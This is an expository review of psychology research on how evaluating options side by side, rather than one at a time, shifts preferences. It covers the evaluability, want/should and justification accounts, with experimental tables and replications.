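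Ethical Systems' *Decision Making* illustrates the gap with a study by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance, who asked young women how they would respond if a job interviewer asked questions such as "Do you have a boyfriend?" The example makes it hard to give "should" a single meaning, because resisting unfair treatment belongs to the should self here but to the want self in the neighbours' dispute.

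In the 2010 model, lapses during the action phase result from ethical fading, in which other concerns, such as money, mask the ethical side of a decision until the person no longer sees it. Rees and colleagues report that negotiators who stood to win $100 misrepresented information more often than those who stood to win $1. They also report that people were less generous in a game when its name included "Wall Street" than when it included "community", although the payoffs were identical.

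This model is about time and attention and doesn't directly predict the effect of joint evaluation, but it suggests that comparison could favour either the moral option or the selfish one. Seeing a video recorder next to cleaner air may draw attention to other people's interests, while seeing $600 next to $500 may draw attention to the money.

People can compare options side by side and still miss an ethical problem. Rees and colleagues describe an exercise in which people advise a client on four investment funds, with nine years of returns for each on one chart. Most recommend the fund with excellent returns and hardly any volatility. That fund's record follows the returns that one of the largest investors with the fraudster Bernard Madoff saw, and such steady gains are too good to be true. Nobody judged the funds separately, so the exercise can't show that comparison made people less suspicious,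 although the fraudulent fund does look best when the four are compared on returns and volatility.

Insofar as the display caused the shifts in the original evidence, and not the change of question that came with it, comparison moved people towards attributes that they would plausibly endorse on reflection. Those attributes are only sometimes moral, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than "comparison makes people more moral". For example, a buyer might compare a cheap supplier with one that has safer factories. Comparison should favour the cheap supplier if the buyer believes that their job is to save the company money, and the safer one if they believe that workers' safety comes first. To predict which way comparison will move people, researchers have to find out beforehand what those people think ought to count.

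## Does comparison just make some attributes easier to judge?

Hsee's evaluability hypothesis explains joint-separate reversals without referring to what people want or think they should choose. It starts from the trouble his students had with the number of KY programs. People who see only one option rely on the attributes they can make sense of. When they see two, they can compare them, and attributes that meant little before start to affect their judgment. If the hypothesis is right, the should options in the founding experiments may have done better in comparisons only because their advantages were hard to judge alone.

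### Turning a number into a judgement

Hsee and colleagues begin with a single attribute. They assume that people care about it and know whether more of it is better or worse. Suppose two applicants to a business school differ only in their admission test scores, 610 and 590. Anyone who sees both will prefer the 610. If different people see each applicant, the ratings depend on what those people know about the test. Hsee and colleagues describe this with an evaluation function, a curve that relates the score to how good it seems:

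- **Flat:** People who know nothing about typical scores can't tell whether 590 or 610 is good, so on average they rate both as neutral.
- **Step:** People who know only the average treat scores above it as good and scores below it as bad. If the average is 600, the two applicants get clearly different ratings. If it is 500, both simply seem good.
- **Sloped:** People who know the worst and best possible scores give every score a different rating. Twenty points make more difference on a test that runs from 550 to 650 than on one that runs from 400 to 800.

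Real curves are less tidy because people guess at what they don't know. Someone who knows only that the average is 600 will still suspect that 601 is nothing special and that 700 is very good, so their curve is shaped like an S rather than a step.

Hsee and colleagues tested these shapes on 294 college students, who imagined working in a university admissions office. They rated the potential of a foreign applicant called Jane from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one of four scores for Jane on an invented test, the Academic Potential Exam. Some students learned nothing about how others had scored, some learned that the average was 1,250, and some learned that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. About 25 students answered each of the 12 versions of the questionnaire.

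| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 | Highest minus lowest rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 | 0.71 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 | 2.28 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 | 5.26 |

Ratings differed more than seven times as much between scores of 1,100 and 1,400 when students knew the range as when they had no information. Without information, no two scores received significantly different ratings. Students who knew the average distinguished scores above it from scores below it, but did not reliably distinguish 1,100 from 1,200 or 1,300 from 1,400. Students who knew the range distinguished all four scores. Their ratings still rose fastest between 1,200 and 1,300, so they seem to have treated the midpoint of the range as a rough average.

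Some of the steepness may come from the design, since students who knew the range could match the worst and best scores to the two ends of the rating scale. The study also supports only the half of the hypothesis about separate evaluation, because nobody in it saw two applicants.

An attribute can be hard to evaluate and still matter a lot. In a 1992 survey that Hsee and colleagues discuss, William Desvousges and his co-workers asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People presumably don't think another 198,000 birds are worth only $8, but without a comparison they had little idea whether 2,000 was many. *How the Evaluability Bias Shapes Transformative Decisions* (2024) similarly argues that in life-changing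 decisions, people may care a lot about the subjective value of an outcome and still give it little weight.

### From one attribute to two

A reversal requires a trade-off in which one option (J) is better on the hard-to-judge attribute and the other (S) is better on the easy-to-judge one. In separate evaluation, people can't tell the options apart on the hard attribute, so they rely on the easy one and rate S higher. In joint evaluation, they can compare the options on each attribute and see J's advantage. Comparison helps them less with the easy attribute because its values were already clear. If J's advantage is big enough, they now rate J higher.

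Some invented numbers show what the hypothesis does and doesn't predict. Suppose J's advantage on its better attribute would be worth 10 points to someone who fully grasped it, and S's advantage on the other would be worth 6. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of these two advantages that register when people see the options separately. J's lead is then

10e₁ − 6e₂.

In joint evaluation both shares are 1, to keep things simple, so J leads by 4.

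| J's better attribute | S's better attribute | J's lead in separate evaluation | J's lead in joint evaluation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hard (e₁ = 0.2) | Easy (e₂ = 0.9) | −3.4 | 4 |
| Hard (e₁ = 0.2) | Hard (e₂ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Easy (e₁ = 0.9) | Easy (e₂ = 0.9) | 3.6 | 4 |

The preference reverses only when one attribute is much harder to judge than the other. If both are hard, J's lead shrinks but J stays ahead. The reversal can go in only one direction, because comparison can only help the option that is better on the harder attribute. An experimenter should therefore be able to create or remove a reversal by changing how easy an attribute is to judge, without altering the options or how much people care about them.

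### Switching a reversal on and off

Hsee tried this in 1996 with 202 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. They imagined shopping for a CD changer, which holds several discs, in a store that sold them for $150 to $300. The two models had the same brand and warranty. One held 5 discs and had total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. Every student read that lower distortion meant better sound quality.

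Some students also read that most CD changers on the market had distortion between 0.002% (best) and 0.012% (worst). Within each information condition, some students saw both models and others saw only one, and all stated how much they would pay.

| Range of distortion given | Evaluation mode | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | Joint | $228 | $204 | $24 |
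| No | Separate | $212 | $256 | −$44 |
| Yes | Joint | $222 | $186 | $36 |
| Yes | Separate | $222 | $177 | $45 |

Without the range, students' preference reversed between separate and joint evaluation (p < .01), although the preference in joint evaluation was borderline on its own (p = .06). With the range, they would pay more for the better-sounding model in both modes.

Students who saw one model also rated how clear an idea they had of each attribute, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the range raised the rating for distortion from 1.98 to 2.53 but left disc capacity at about 3.2. Distortion was still harder to judge, but the gap had narrowed enough for the reversal to disappear.

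Nearly all of the change in separate evaluation came from the 20-disc model, whose price fell by $79, while the other model's price rose by $10. Distortion of 0.01% sounds tiny to someone who doesn't know that it is close to the worst on the market. This suggests that the content of the information mattered, not just its presence. If students had read that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 1%, both models would have looked excellent, and the one with more discs would probably have kept its lead in separate evaluation. The hypothesis also predicts this, because a given difference in distortion affects judgements less when the range is wide.

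Another of Hsee's 1996 experiments shows that information can also create a reversal. He asked 98 University of Chicago students how much they would pay for televisions that differed on two index numbers. One scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty; the other scored 40 and 18. At first students knew only that higher numbers were better. They offered more for the clearer television whether they saw the two together or one at a time, although the difference was not significant when they saw one at a time. Then they learned that the warranty number stood for months. Students who saw both televisions together still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw one at a time offered more for the one with the longer warranty.

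That reversal was statistically significant (p < .01), although the preference in separate evaluation was not significant on its own (p = .12). Every student answered the two versions in the same order, so practice could have contributed. The CD-changer experiment avoids this problem because different students received each version.

### Neighbours and job offers

Hsee and colleagues explain the neighbours' dispute in the same way. Someone who sees a settlement of $500 doesn't know whether that is good for a vacant lot, but can tell at once whether the neighbour gets the same amount. Attributes with only two possible values are often easy to judge, because people who see one value know what the alternative is. $600 is plainly better than $500 when the two are seen together, so comparison favours the larger payoff. The same explanation applies to the election, since few voters know whether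 5,000 jobs is a lot for a congressional district, but everyone knows that a criminal conviction is bad.

An amount of money may be hard to judge even when its value is familiar. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in a foreign country. This explanation fits the vacant lot well but the job offers less well, because the business students who judged the offers had a fair idea of what such jobs paid. Hsee and colleagues concede this in a footnote, and suggest that comparison made even familiar salaries easier to judge. But almost any quantity becomes a little clearer next to another, so the hypothesis is much weaker if that small gain is enough.

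In the neighbours' experiment, participants in the separate condition rated several settlements in turn, which should have taught them roughly what sums to expect. Most still rated the equal split higher. Perhaps they didn't use the earlier sums to judge the later ones, or perhaps the $600 wasn't very hard to judge and something else made the unequal settlement unattractive. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because Bazerman, Loewenstein and White varied neither what participants knew about typical settlements nor how easily they could judge the money.

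Hsee's method with the CD changers would suit this case well. Researchers could tell participants that people in their position usually receive between $480 and $620, then show each participant one settlement. If the money was simply hard to judge, knowing the range should shift ratings towards the $600 settlement, but it should leave resentment at the neighbour's $800 largely unchanged.

### Judging things against their own kind

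Skin cancer check-ups and safe breeding areas for mammals have no obvious attributes in common, so it is less clear what comparison could make easier to judge. Hsee and colleagues address this with norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people who judge a thing in isolation tend to compare it with typical members of its category.

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 83 students to imagine a leaving present from a friend. Some imagined a $45 wool scarf from a store whose scarves cost between $5 and $50. Others imagined a $55 wool coat from a store whose coats cost between $50 and $500. The scarf group rated the friend as more generous (5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the coat cost more. The scarf seemed more generous because it was expensive for a scarf, while the coat was cheap for a coat.

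The scarf study had no joint condition, but Hsee's next experiment did. He showed 69 students drawings of ice cream from vendors on a Chicago beach. One vendor put 8 ounces into a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. Students who saw only one serving would pay $1.66 for the larger and $2.26 for the smaller. Students who saw both would pay $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. Without a second serving for comparison, students used the cup size as a standard, as people in the scarf study had used the category.

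Hsee and colleagues explain the choice between multiple myeloma and cyanide fishing in the same way. People who see only the disease compare it with other threats to human health, and it seems relatively minor. People who see only cyanide fishing compare it with other environmental problems, and it seems serious. People who see both compare them directly and conclude that a human health problem matters more. On this account, a problem's absolute importance is hard to judge when it is seen alone, but its rank among problems of the same kind is easy to judge.

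This account also fits the lack of a significant shift in Kahneman and Ritov's pairs of similar causes. People would presumably put pine disease and Spanish moss in the same category, so they would judge them by the same standard whether they saw them together or separately. The account fits the pair of skin cancer and mammals less well. If people judged each cause by its rank within its category, the mammals should have seemed more important in separate evaluation, but skin cancer was rated more important.

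### Objections to the want and should account

Bazerman co-wrote the 1999 review that compared evaluability with his own theory from the year before. He had also worked with Loewenstein and Sally Blount on an unpublished 1993 manuscript that explained reversals by how ambiguous an attribute was, an idea close to Hsee's. The review's criticism is accordingly mild. Hsee and colleagues call the want and should account an appealing explanation for conflicts between money and fairness, and leave open whether those results come from wants and shoulds, from evaluability or from both. However, they think it falls short as a general explanation in two respects.

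Researchers often can't tell beforehand which attribute is the want and which is the should. Hsee's job applicants are one example. Evaluability is easier to determine in advance, because researchers can ask people how clear an idea they have of what each number means.

They also point out that the want and should account does not explain why information about an attribute can remove a reversal. Learning the usual range of distortion doesn't obviously make a shopper calmer or more far-sighted. A defender who calls the extra discs the want attribute and the better sound the should attribute would have to explain why a fact about the market strengthens the should self, because the should option won in separate evaluation as soon as students knew the range.

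The televisions are an even harder case, although Hsee and colleagues don't use them in this way. A clear picture gives pleasure from the first evening, while a warranty is useful only if something breaks later. If either television is the should option under the utility definition, it is surely the one with the longer warranty. Yet comparison favoured the one with the clearer picture. The defender's best answer is that a clear picture also gives pleasure for years, so that television may be better both now and later. But in that case the preference reversed without any conflict between want and should.

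This shows that joint-separate reversals can happen without wants and shoulds, so a reversal is not in itself evidence of an inner conflict. Wants and shoulds may still have played a part in the neighbours' dispute.

### Does damage make something less of a "want"?

Milkman and colleagues replied in 2008 that Hsee's results are also consistent with their own account. In one of the two studies they discuss in detail, 116 students said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. In the other study, students priced sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces, and the larger had the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. In both studies, the damaged option did better when students saw the two together than when they saw each alone.

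Milkman and colleagues argue that damage provokes a negative visceral reaction, so the undamaged option is the "want" option and the damaged one, which has more of what people know they ought to care about, is the "should" option. This is a reasonable use of their definition for the dictionaries, since a torn cover is unpleasant to look at now, while 10,000 extra entries will be useful for years. Someone could have assigned these labels before seeing the results. The dinnerware is similar, though the unpleasantness should be short-lived, because the owner can throw the broken pieces away and still have the larger set.

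Milkman and colleagues mention the ice cream, the CD changers and the job applicants in the same passage, but don't say which options are "want" and which are "should". The ice cream is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that comparison favours should options, because the larger serving gained from comparison. Almost all the pleasure of eating ice cream is immediate, and 8 ounces give more pleasure than 7. The extra ounce does nothing for the buyer's health later. On their definition, the larger serving is therefore either the want option or simply the better one.

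The reply could be stretched to cover this case, but it would then explain very little, because no result could prove it wrong. One might say that a half-empty cup causes a pang of disappointment, while a sensible buyer knows that the quantity of ice cream matters. "Should" would then mean something like "whatever a careful person would attend to" rather than greater utility in the future, and any attribute that does well in separate evaluation could be called visceral afterwards.

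The want/should account is falsifiable if researchers first label which options are "want" and which are "should", either by applying the definition strictly or by asking other people to rate the options, as Milkman and colleagues did with films. Under the strict definition, the dictionaries support the account, the televisions and the ice cream either count against it or fall outside its scope, and the job applicants can't be classified.

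The same complaint applies, less strongly, to the evaluability hypothesis. Hsee acknowledged in 1996 that he had explained the earlier reversals after the fact, so he ran new experiments to test the hypothesis's predictions. For the neighbours, the election and the good causes, the claim that one attribute was harder to judge remains an assumption.

The two accounts are hard to separate partly because the same features, such as a torn cover, are often both vivid and easy to judge. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, a review by Lu and Hsee (2018), describes two job candidates, one good-looking but less experienced and the other plain but more experienced. The good-looking candidate does better in separate evaluation, and the experienced one does better in joint evaluation. Good looks are tempting, and an employer probably shouldn't count them, but they are also easier than experience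 to judge without a comparison.

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by telling everyone how much experience applicants usually have. Evaluability would explain the reversal if the good-looking candidate then lost the advantage in separate evaluation, while attraction would be the better explanation if the advantage survived. The review article *When Is More Better?* (2005) supports treating these as different influences. It separates three factors: evaluability, whether people value something by feeling or by calculation, and whether they judge options jointly or separately.

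### What later research added

In 2010, Hsee and Zhang broadened the hypothesis into a theory in *General Evaluability Theory*. The theory addresses when people are sensitive to differences in something they care about, such as income or temperature, and when they mispredict that sensitivity. Lu and Hsee list three things that determine how easy an attribute is to evaluate: whether people see the options together or separately, what they know about the attribute, and whether they judge it by an inherent standard or a learned one. Seeing options together is therefore only one way to make an attribute easier to judge. Lu and Hsee still include the want/should account as one of several competing explanations.

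In a different line of work, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people who know little about a market sensibly use the options they see to guess what else is on offer. Someone who sees only a programmer with 70 programs may assume that 70 is ordinary, but seeing another programmer with 10 gives them reason to think 70 is a lot.

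Sher and McKenzie had tested this in 2014 with a version of Hsee's job applicants. One group of participants saw one or both applicants and estimated how many programs applicants typically write. The researchers gave these estimates, as background information, to a second group, whose members each evaluated only one applicant. The second group's salary offers showed the same reversal, so beliefs about typical applicants can produce it even when people don't face a trade-off between two applicants.

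If comparison works by making differences visible, it should also make some differences seem more important than they are. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shopper who tries two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, with nothing to compare them to, the shopper can't hear the improvement but sees the ugly speakers every day. Comparison leads the shopper to the less satisfying option in the long run, the opposite of what the want and should account would predict. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that joint evaluation is not automatically more reliable because it provides more information.

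Experiments give some support to the loudspeaker example. Hsee and Zhang proposed in 2004 that people comparing outcomes overestimate how differently those outcomes will make them feel. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of their experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021). In the first, people who saw several scenarios together expected a larger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies of a book, or 160 and 240, than was found when the scenarios were evaluated separately. They did not overestimate the effect of differences in kind. The entry on FORRT's *Distinction Bias* in an online atlas of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

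Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's scarf and coat, ice cream and dinnerware studies with 403 participants, having registered their plans in advance. Their paper, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, is the most direct recent check of Hsee's reversals. The figures below are effect sizes in standard deviations. The 2023 figures for joint evaluation use a slightly different measure from the originals, so those two columns are only roughly comparable.

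| Study | Separate: lower-value option rated higher, 1998 | Separate, 2023 | Joint: higher-value option rated higher, 1998 | Joint, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 | Not tested | Not reported |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising part of each result held up, as people who saw one option at a time still valued the option with less more highly than the option with more. The evidence for the expected preference in joint evaluation was weaker. People who saw both sets of dinnerware did not clearly prefer the one with more intact pieces (the interval around the estimate runs from −0.05 to 0.23). A conference talk on the project, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), discusses this puzzle. Without a preference for the larger set in joint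 evaluation, the dinnerware study shows a change in preference but not a full reversal. Perhaps broken crockery puts people off even when they can count the intact pieces. Milkman and colleagues described roughly this reaction, though here comparison would not have overcome it.

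## Does comparison make people choose what they can justify?

Okada (2005), in *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods*, proposed that comparison favours practical purchases over enjoyable ones because practical purchases are easier to justify. People know that a restaurant dinner is more fun than a bag of groceries without seeing the two side by side, but when they have to choose between them, they may find the groceries easier to defend. If comparison makes people neglect attributes they already understand, evaluability can't fully explain its effects.

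### Why fun needs an excuse

Okada calls goods hedonic if their main benefit is enjoyment and utilitarian if it is practical. She argues that spending on enjoyment is harder to justify because its benefits are hard to quantify and people feel guilty about it, partly because they consider it wasteful. Consistent with this, earlier research she cites found that people indulge themselves more readily after working for a treat, or when part of the price goes to charity, and that they enjoy receiving luxuries they wouldn't buy for themselves.

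A person who sees only a hedonic item can usually find a reason to have it. A practical item next to it makes it harder to justify, because the hedonic item then looks more like a luxury and choosing it means turning down something useful. In Okada's example, a shopper who sees a DVD player in a store might buy it, but the same shopper might choose a food processor when deciding which of the two to spend $100 on.

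Okada disagrees with the want and should account mainly about reflection, the idea that people think more carefully when they see several options. Bazerman and colleagues' examples of wants included smoking and risky sex, which bring pleasure now and predictable harm later. More thought favours the should option in such cases because its consequences are clearly better. But a DVD player does no harm, and a food processor isn't clearly better in the long run. Thinking harder gives no general reason to prefer either, so reflection alone can't explain why comparison would favour the food processor. Okada accepts that reflection may matter for wants and shoulds, but argues that justification predicts the same result there and also applies to harmless pleasures.

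Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) support part of this distinction. They argue that choosing pleasure over practicality is a failure of self-control only if the choice goes against the person's long-term goals and the person expects to regret it.

### Desserts and gift certificates

Okada first looked at sales of two desserts at a restaurant on three consecutive Tuesdays. One was a cheesecake with Irish cream, cookies and chocolate chips, and the other was a low-fat cheesecake that the menu presented as a healthy alternative. All 25 people in a pretest considered the Irish cream cheesecake more hedonic.

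| Desserts on offer | Diners | Ordered Irish cream cheesecake | Ordered low-fat cheesecake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Irish cream only | 86 | 26 (30%) | – |
| Low-fat only | 83 | – | 23 (28%) |
| Both | about 87 | 18 (21%) | 30 (34%) |

The desserts were about equally popular when offered alone, but the low-fat cheesecake sold better when diners could choose either. It ran out that night, so it might have sold even more. The diners were spending their own money and made the same kind of decision each night, so a switch from rating to choosing can't explain the result. However, three evenings are not much evidence, and a direct test of the change in relative popularity, using the published counts, gives a p-value of about .12. The low-fat cheesecake is presumably better for the diner's health, so reflection could explain this result too.

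The next experiment used options that did not obviously differ in healthiness. Eighty undergraduates filled in four questionnaires, three weeks apart and in varying order. In one, they rated from 0 to 6 how valuable a $50 certificate for their local supermarket was, how well off it would make them, and how happy they would be with it. In another, they rated a $50 certificate for a restaurant of their choice on the same three scales. The restaurant certificate scored higher, at 12.7 out of 18 against 11.2 (p < .01).

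When the students chose between the certificates in a third questionnaire, 45 chose groceries and 35 chose dinner. This 56% majority is not significantly more than half (p = .13), so the experiment shows a shift towards groceries but does not firmly establish a full reversal.

The remaining questionnaire tested the explanation. Students imagined that a friend would choose for them, and said which certificate they hoped the friend would pick. They still saw both options, so Okada expected them to reflect just as much, but they no longer had to justify the choice. This time 47 wanted dinner and 33 wanted groceries.

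| Students' separate ratings | Number | Chose dinner themselves | Hoped a friend would choose dinner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dinner higher | 47 | 28 | 33 |
| Both equal | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Groceries higher | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| All students | 80 | 35 | 47 |

Of the students who had rated dinner higher, 40% chose groceries, while only 16% of those who had rated groceries higher chose dinner. Random mistakes should produce similar rates in both groups, so the difference is some evidence of a real shift (p = .03).

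The friend result is weaker than Okada reports. She gives p = .01 for the preference for dinner, but her calculation seems to treat the 59% who wanted dinner and the 41% who wanted groceries as two separate groups of students. Applying the test she used for the students' own choices gives about p = .06. The rise from 35 to 47 students matters more for her theory, but its reliability depends on how many students switched in each direction, which the published counts don't show.

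Reflection may favour the groceries after all, because students have to buy food anyway, so a grocery certificate leaves them with $50 to spend on whatever they like, including dinner. The friend test partly answers this objection, because the certificate saves a student the same money whoever chooses it. But students may have thought less carefully about a decision that wasn't theirs. They may also have seen a certificate from a friend as a present or an invitation to eat together.

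Okada removed the responsibility for choosing only when people saw both certificates, and she compared ratings of single certificates with a choice between two. One rating scale measured happiness, which probably favoured the dinner. Her results therefore suggest that responsibility affects choices between fun and practical things, but they provide less evidence about whether the comparison itself creates the need for a justification.

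Okada ran two further studies, reasoning that people find it easier to justify spending time than money because the value of an hour is vague. In the first, she asked 39 customers who had just bought the same Nikon camera how long they would have travelled to get it for $50 less. Those who considered the camera relatively hedonic said 60.5 minutes on average, and the others said 52.5. The second was an experiment with 180 students and five products, from a portable CD player to a dictionary. Students were willing to spend relatively more working time on products they considered hedonic, and relatively more money on practical ones. Both results fit the idea that people need to justify buying things for pleasure, but neither study varied whether people saw options together.

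### A small study with the opposite result

Rucker and Du (2007), in *Promotional Frames and Consumer Decision Making*, found the reverse of Okada's pattern. They asked 42 student volunteers whether a free gift would prompt them to travel 20 miles to buy a $100 pair of jeans. The gift was a plain T-shirt, a school T-shirt, a designer T-shirt or $15 in cash. Four groups each considered one gift, and a fifth saw all four.

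The plain T-shirt, which was high in usefulness and low in enjoyment, got more positive answers alone than in the set (p < .01). The designer T-shirt, which was low in usefulness and high in enjoyment, did better in the set (p < .05). Rucker and Du attribute this to contrast rather than guilt. A designer T-shirt presumably looks more special next to a plain one.

A typical group had only eight or nine students, so a few different answers could have changed these results. The gifts were also free, and in Okada's theory, people feel less guilty about luxuries they receive as presents. That might make her effect weak here, but it doesn't explain why the effect reversed. The study suggests that comparison can make a hedonic item's advantages easier to see, and that this may outweigh any extra guilt when that guilt is small.

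### One attribute at a time

Okada's certificates differ in many ways, as do most pairs in this literature, so it is hard to tell what comparison has changed. When comparison favours an experienced job applicant over a good-looking one, for example, it may have made experience count for more, looks count for less, or both.

Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, avoid this problem by studying options that differ on only one attribute. They ask whether that attribute has a greater effect when people see the options together or separately. They argue that this depends both on the attribute's evaluability and on its justifiability, which is whether people believe they should base their decision on it.

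Li and Hsee make two predictions:

- **Justifiable but hard to judge:** The attribute has a greater effect in joint evaluation. Their example is whether an applicant for a programming job has written 100 or 200 programs.
- **Easy to judge but unjustifiable:** The attribute has a greater effect in separate evaluation. Their example is whether the applicant belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination.

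Researchers had already tested the first prediction in work on the evaluability hypothesis, but the second was new. An employer who sees only a minority applicant can offer a low salary and attribute it to something other than prejudice, perhaps without noticing the prejudice. If the employer also sees a majority applicant with an identical record, only group membership could explain a difference in pay. Comparing applicants side by side may therefore reduce bias in hiring.

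Four experiments supported the two predictions, especially the second. One took place in a natural setting. Another varied evaluability and justifiability independently. This matters because if the attributes that people find easy to judge also tend to be the ones they consider irrelevant, an experimenter who varies only one property can't tell which is responsible.

A rough formula, which is not Li and Hsee's own, shows how the predictions work. Let D be the difference that an attribute would make to someone who understood it fully and felt free to act on it. Let e be its evaluability and j its justifiability, both between 0 and 1. If people in separate evaluation are limited mainly by what they can judge, and people in joint evaluation mainly by what they can justify, then

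effect in separate evaluation = eD, and effect in joint evaluation = jD.

Comparison increases an attribute's effect when j is greater than e. If D is 10 points, comparing applicants raises the effect of the number of programs (e = 0.2, j = 0.9) from 2 points to 9 and lowers the effect of group membership (e = 0.9, j = 0.2) from 9 points to 2. The formula exaggerates these changes, because people who see only one applicant can also catch themselves being unfair. But it shows that comparison can raise the influence of one attribute and lower that of another for different reasons.

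### Where moral attributes belong

The grid below applies the theory to moral attributes. Apart from group membership, the placements are informal judgements about what most people would say.

| | Easy to judge alone | Hard to judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People think it should count** | An equal split; an open insult. **No clear prediction** | Number of lives saved. **More weight in joint evaluation** |
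| **People think it should not count** | A candidate's group membership. **More weight in separate evaluation** | Number of fines a candidate's father has had. **No clear prediction** |

The number of lives saved is the clearest case in which comparison should strengthen a moral consideration. Almost everyone agrees that this number should count, but few people know whether 2,000 lives is a lot for a safety programme to save.

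The effect of comparison is harder to predict for an equal split or an open insult. People can recognise both immediately, and most would say that both matter morally, so comparison clarifies little and gives people no obvious reason to disregard them. In the formula, e and j are both high, and the direction of any change depends on which is slightly higher. The effect on the father's fines is uncertain for a different reason. Seeing two candidates may help an employer realise that six fines is a lot, but it may also help them realise that a parent's fines are a bad reason to reject anyone.

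An attribute's place in the grid also depends on the decision. Most people think an insult should count when they judge the person who made it, but they may think it should count much less when they decide whether to accept a good offer from that person. In that case, comparison should reduce the insult's effect.

In the neighbours' dispute, the equal split did worse when participants saw both settlements. The theory can explain this result if participants felt they shouldn't give up $100 just because the neighbour would get more. It can also explain the result if comparison only made the $600 easier to appreciate, without changing how much equality mattered. Li and Hsee's method could separate these possibilities. To test whether comparison weakens the preference for equality, one pair of settlements could give the participant $500 both times and the neighbour either $500 or $700. To test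 whether it strengthens the preference for money, another pair could give both people either $500 or $600.

Justifiability, as Li and Hsee define it, depends on what people believe. An employer who sincerely thinks that a minority applicant deserves less would feel no need to hide it, so comparison should not restrain that employer. A justifiable choice also doesn't have to be a good one. Hsee's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) summarises another 2019 paper by Li and Hsee, in which people encouraged to be "rational" were more likely to choose options that made them less happy and had no other benefits. They apparently took being rational to mean ignoring their feelings.

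### Excuses and earlier encounters

People may feel that they have to justify unequal treatment even without a full side-by-side display. Li and Hsee (2021) studied people who met an advantaged and a disadvantaged person one after the other. For example, a vendor might quote a price to an attractive customer and then to an unattractive one. In three experiments on appearance, nationality and gender, coming second rather than first led to better treatment for the disadvantaged person and worse treatment for the advantaged person.

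The need for a justification explains the effects better than anchoring, in which the first price pulls the second one towards it. The effects appeared only when people thought the difference between the customers didn't justify treating them differently, but anchoring should have produced them for justifiable differences as well. However, some of the gain in fairness comes from treating the advantaged customer worse.

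A second difference between the options can remove the restraint by giving people an excuse. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) analyses a hypothetical film-goer who would rather not sit with a disabled stranger. If the stranger's room and an empty room are showing the same film, the film-goer joins the stranger, since leaving would look like prejudice. If the empty room is showing a different film, the film-goer goes there, even if they like that film less, because they can claim to prefer it.

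Li and Hsee therefore tested comparison in its most favourable case, with identical applicants. Real applicants also differ in their schools, hobbies and former employers, and a prejudiced employer can use any of these differences to justify a choice. Side-by-side evaluation should reduce discrimination most when the applicants are otherwise similar, or when the employer has to say in advance which differences will count.

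### Striking out the worst options

Guilt can also be part of a formal model of choice. Borah and Garg (2021), in *Torn between want and should*, describe a person who has two rankings of the same options, one for what they want and one for what they think they should choose. The person chooses in two steps:

1. They strike out one or more of the options that rank lowest on the should ranking, because choosing these would make them feel especially guilty. At least one option has to remain.
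2. They pick whichever remaining option ranks highest on the want ranking.

If the menu has only one option, the person doesn't eliminate anything. Borah and Garg's example is a dieter deciding whether to have a cola. The dieter thinks they should choose no cola first, then a small cola, then a large one, but may want them in the reverse order.

| Menu | Struck out | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Small cola | Nothing | Small cola |
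| No cola, small cola | Small cola | No cola |
| No cola, small cola, large cola | Large cola | Small cola |

The first two rows show an extreme form of the 1998 claim. With two options, the person must strike out exactly one, so they always end up with the should option, however much they want the other. The should ranking has no effect when there is only one option.

People rarely face a menu of one, because they can normally decline. A dieter offered only a small cola can still choose no cola, and the model predicts that they will. Rating tasks come closer to a menu of one, since people can't refuse the option and can only say how good it is. The model therefore suggests that joint and separate evaluation should differ more when people rate a single option than when they decide whether to take it.

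The model is also too strict to describe actual choices between two options. In Okada's experiment, 35 of 80 students chose dinner over groceries. According to the model, all 35 must have thought they *should* choose dinner. Some probably did, but others may have wanted dinner enough to put up with the guilt, which the model doesn't allow for.

The third row of the table shows that adding options doesn't always help the should option. The large cola becomes the worst thing the dieter could order, which makes the small one feel acceptable. Borah and Garg explain the results of a 2007 experiment on generosity by John List in the same way. Two players each received $5, and one received another $5 to divide between them. Of the players who could only keep or share the extra $5, 71% gave some of it away, and the average gift was $1.33. When players could also take $1 from the other player, only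 35% gave anything, and the average fell to $0.33. Keeping all the extra money may have felt less selfish when they could also take money from the other player.

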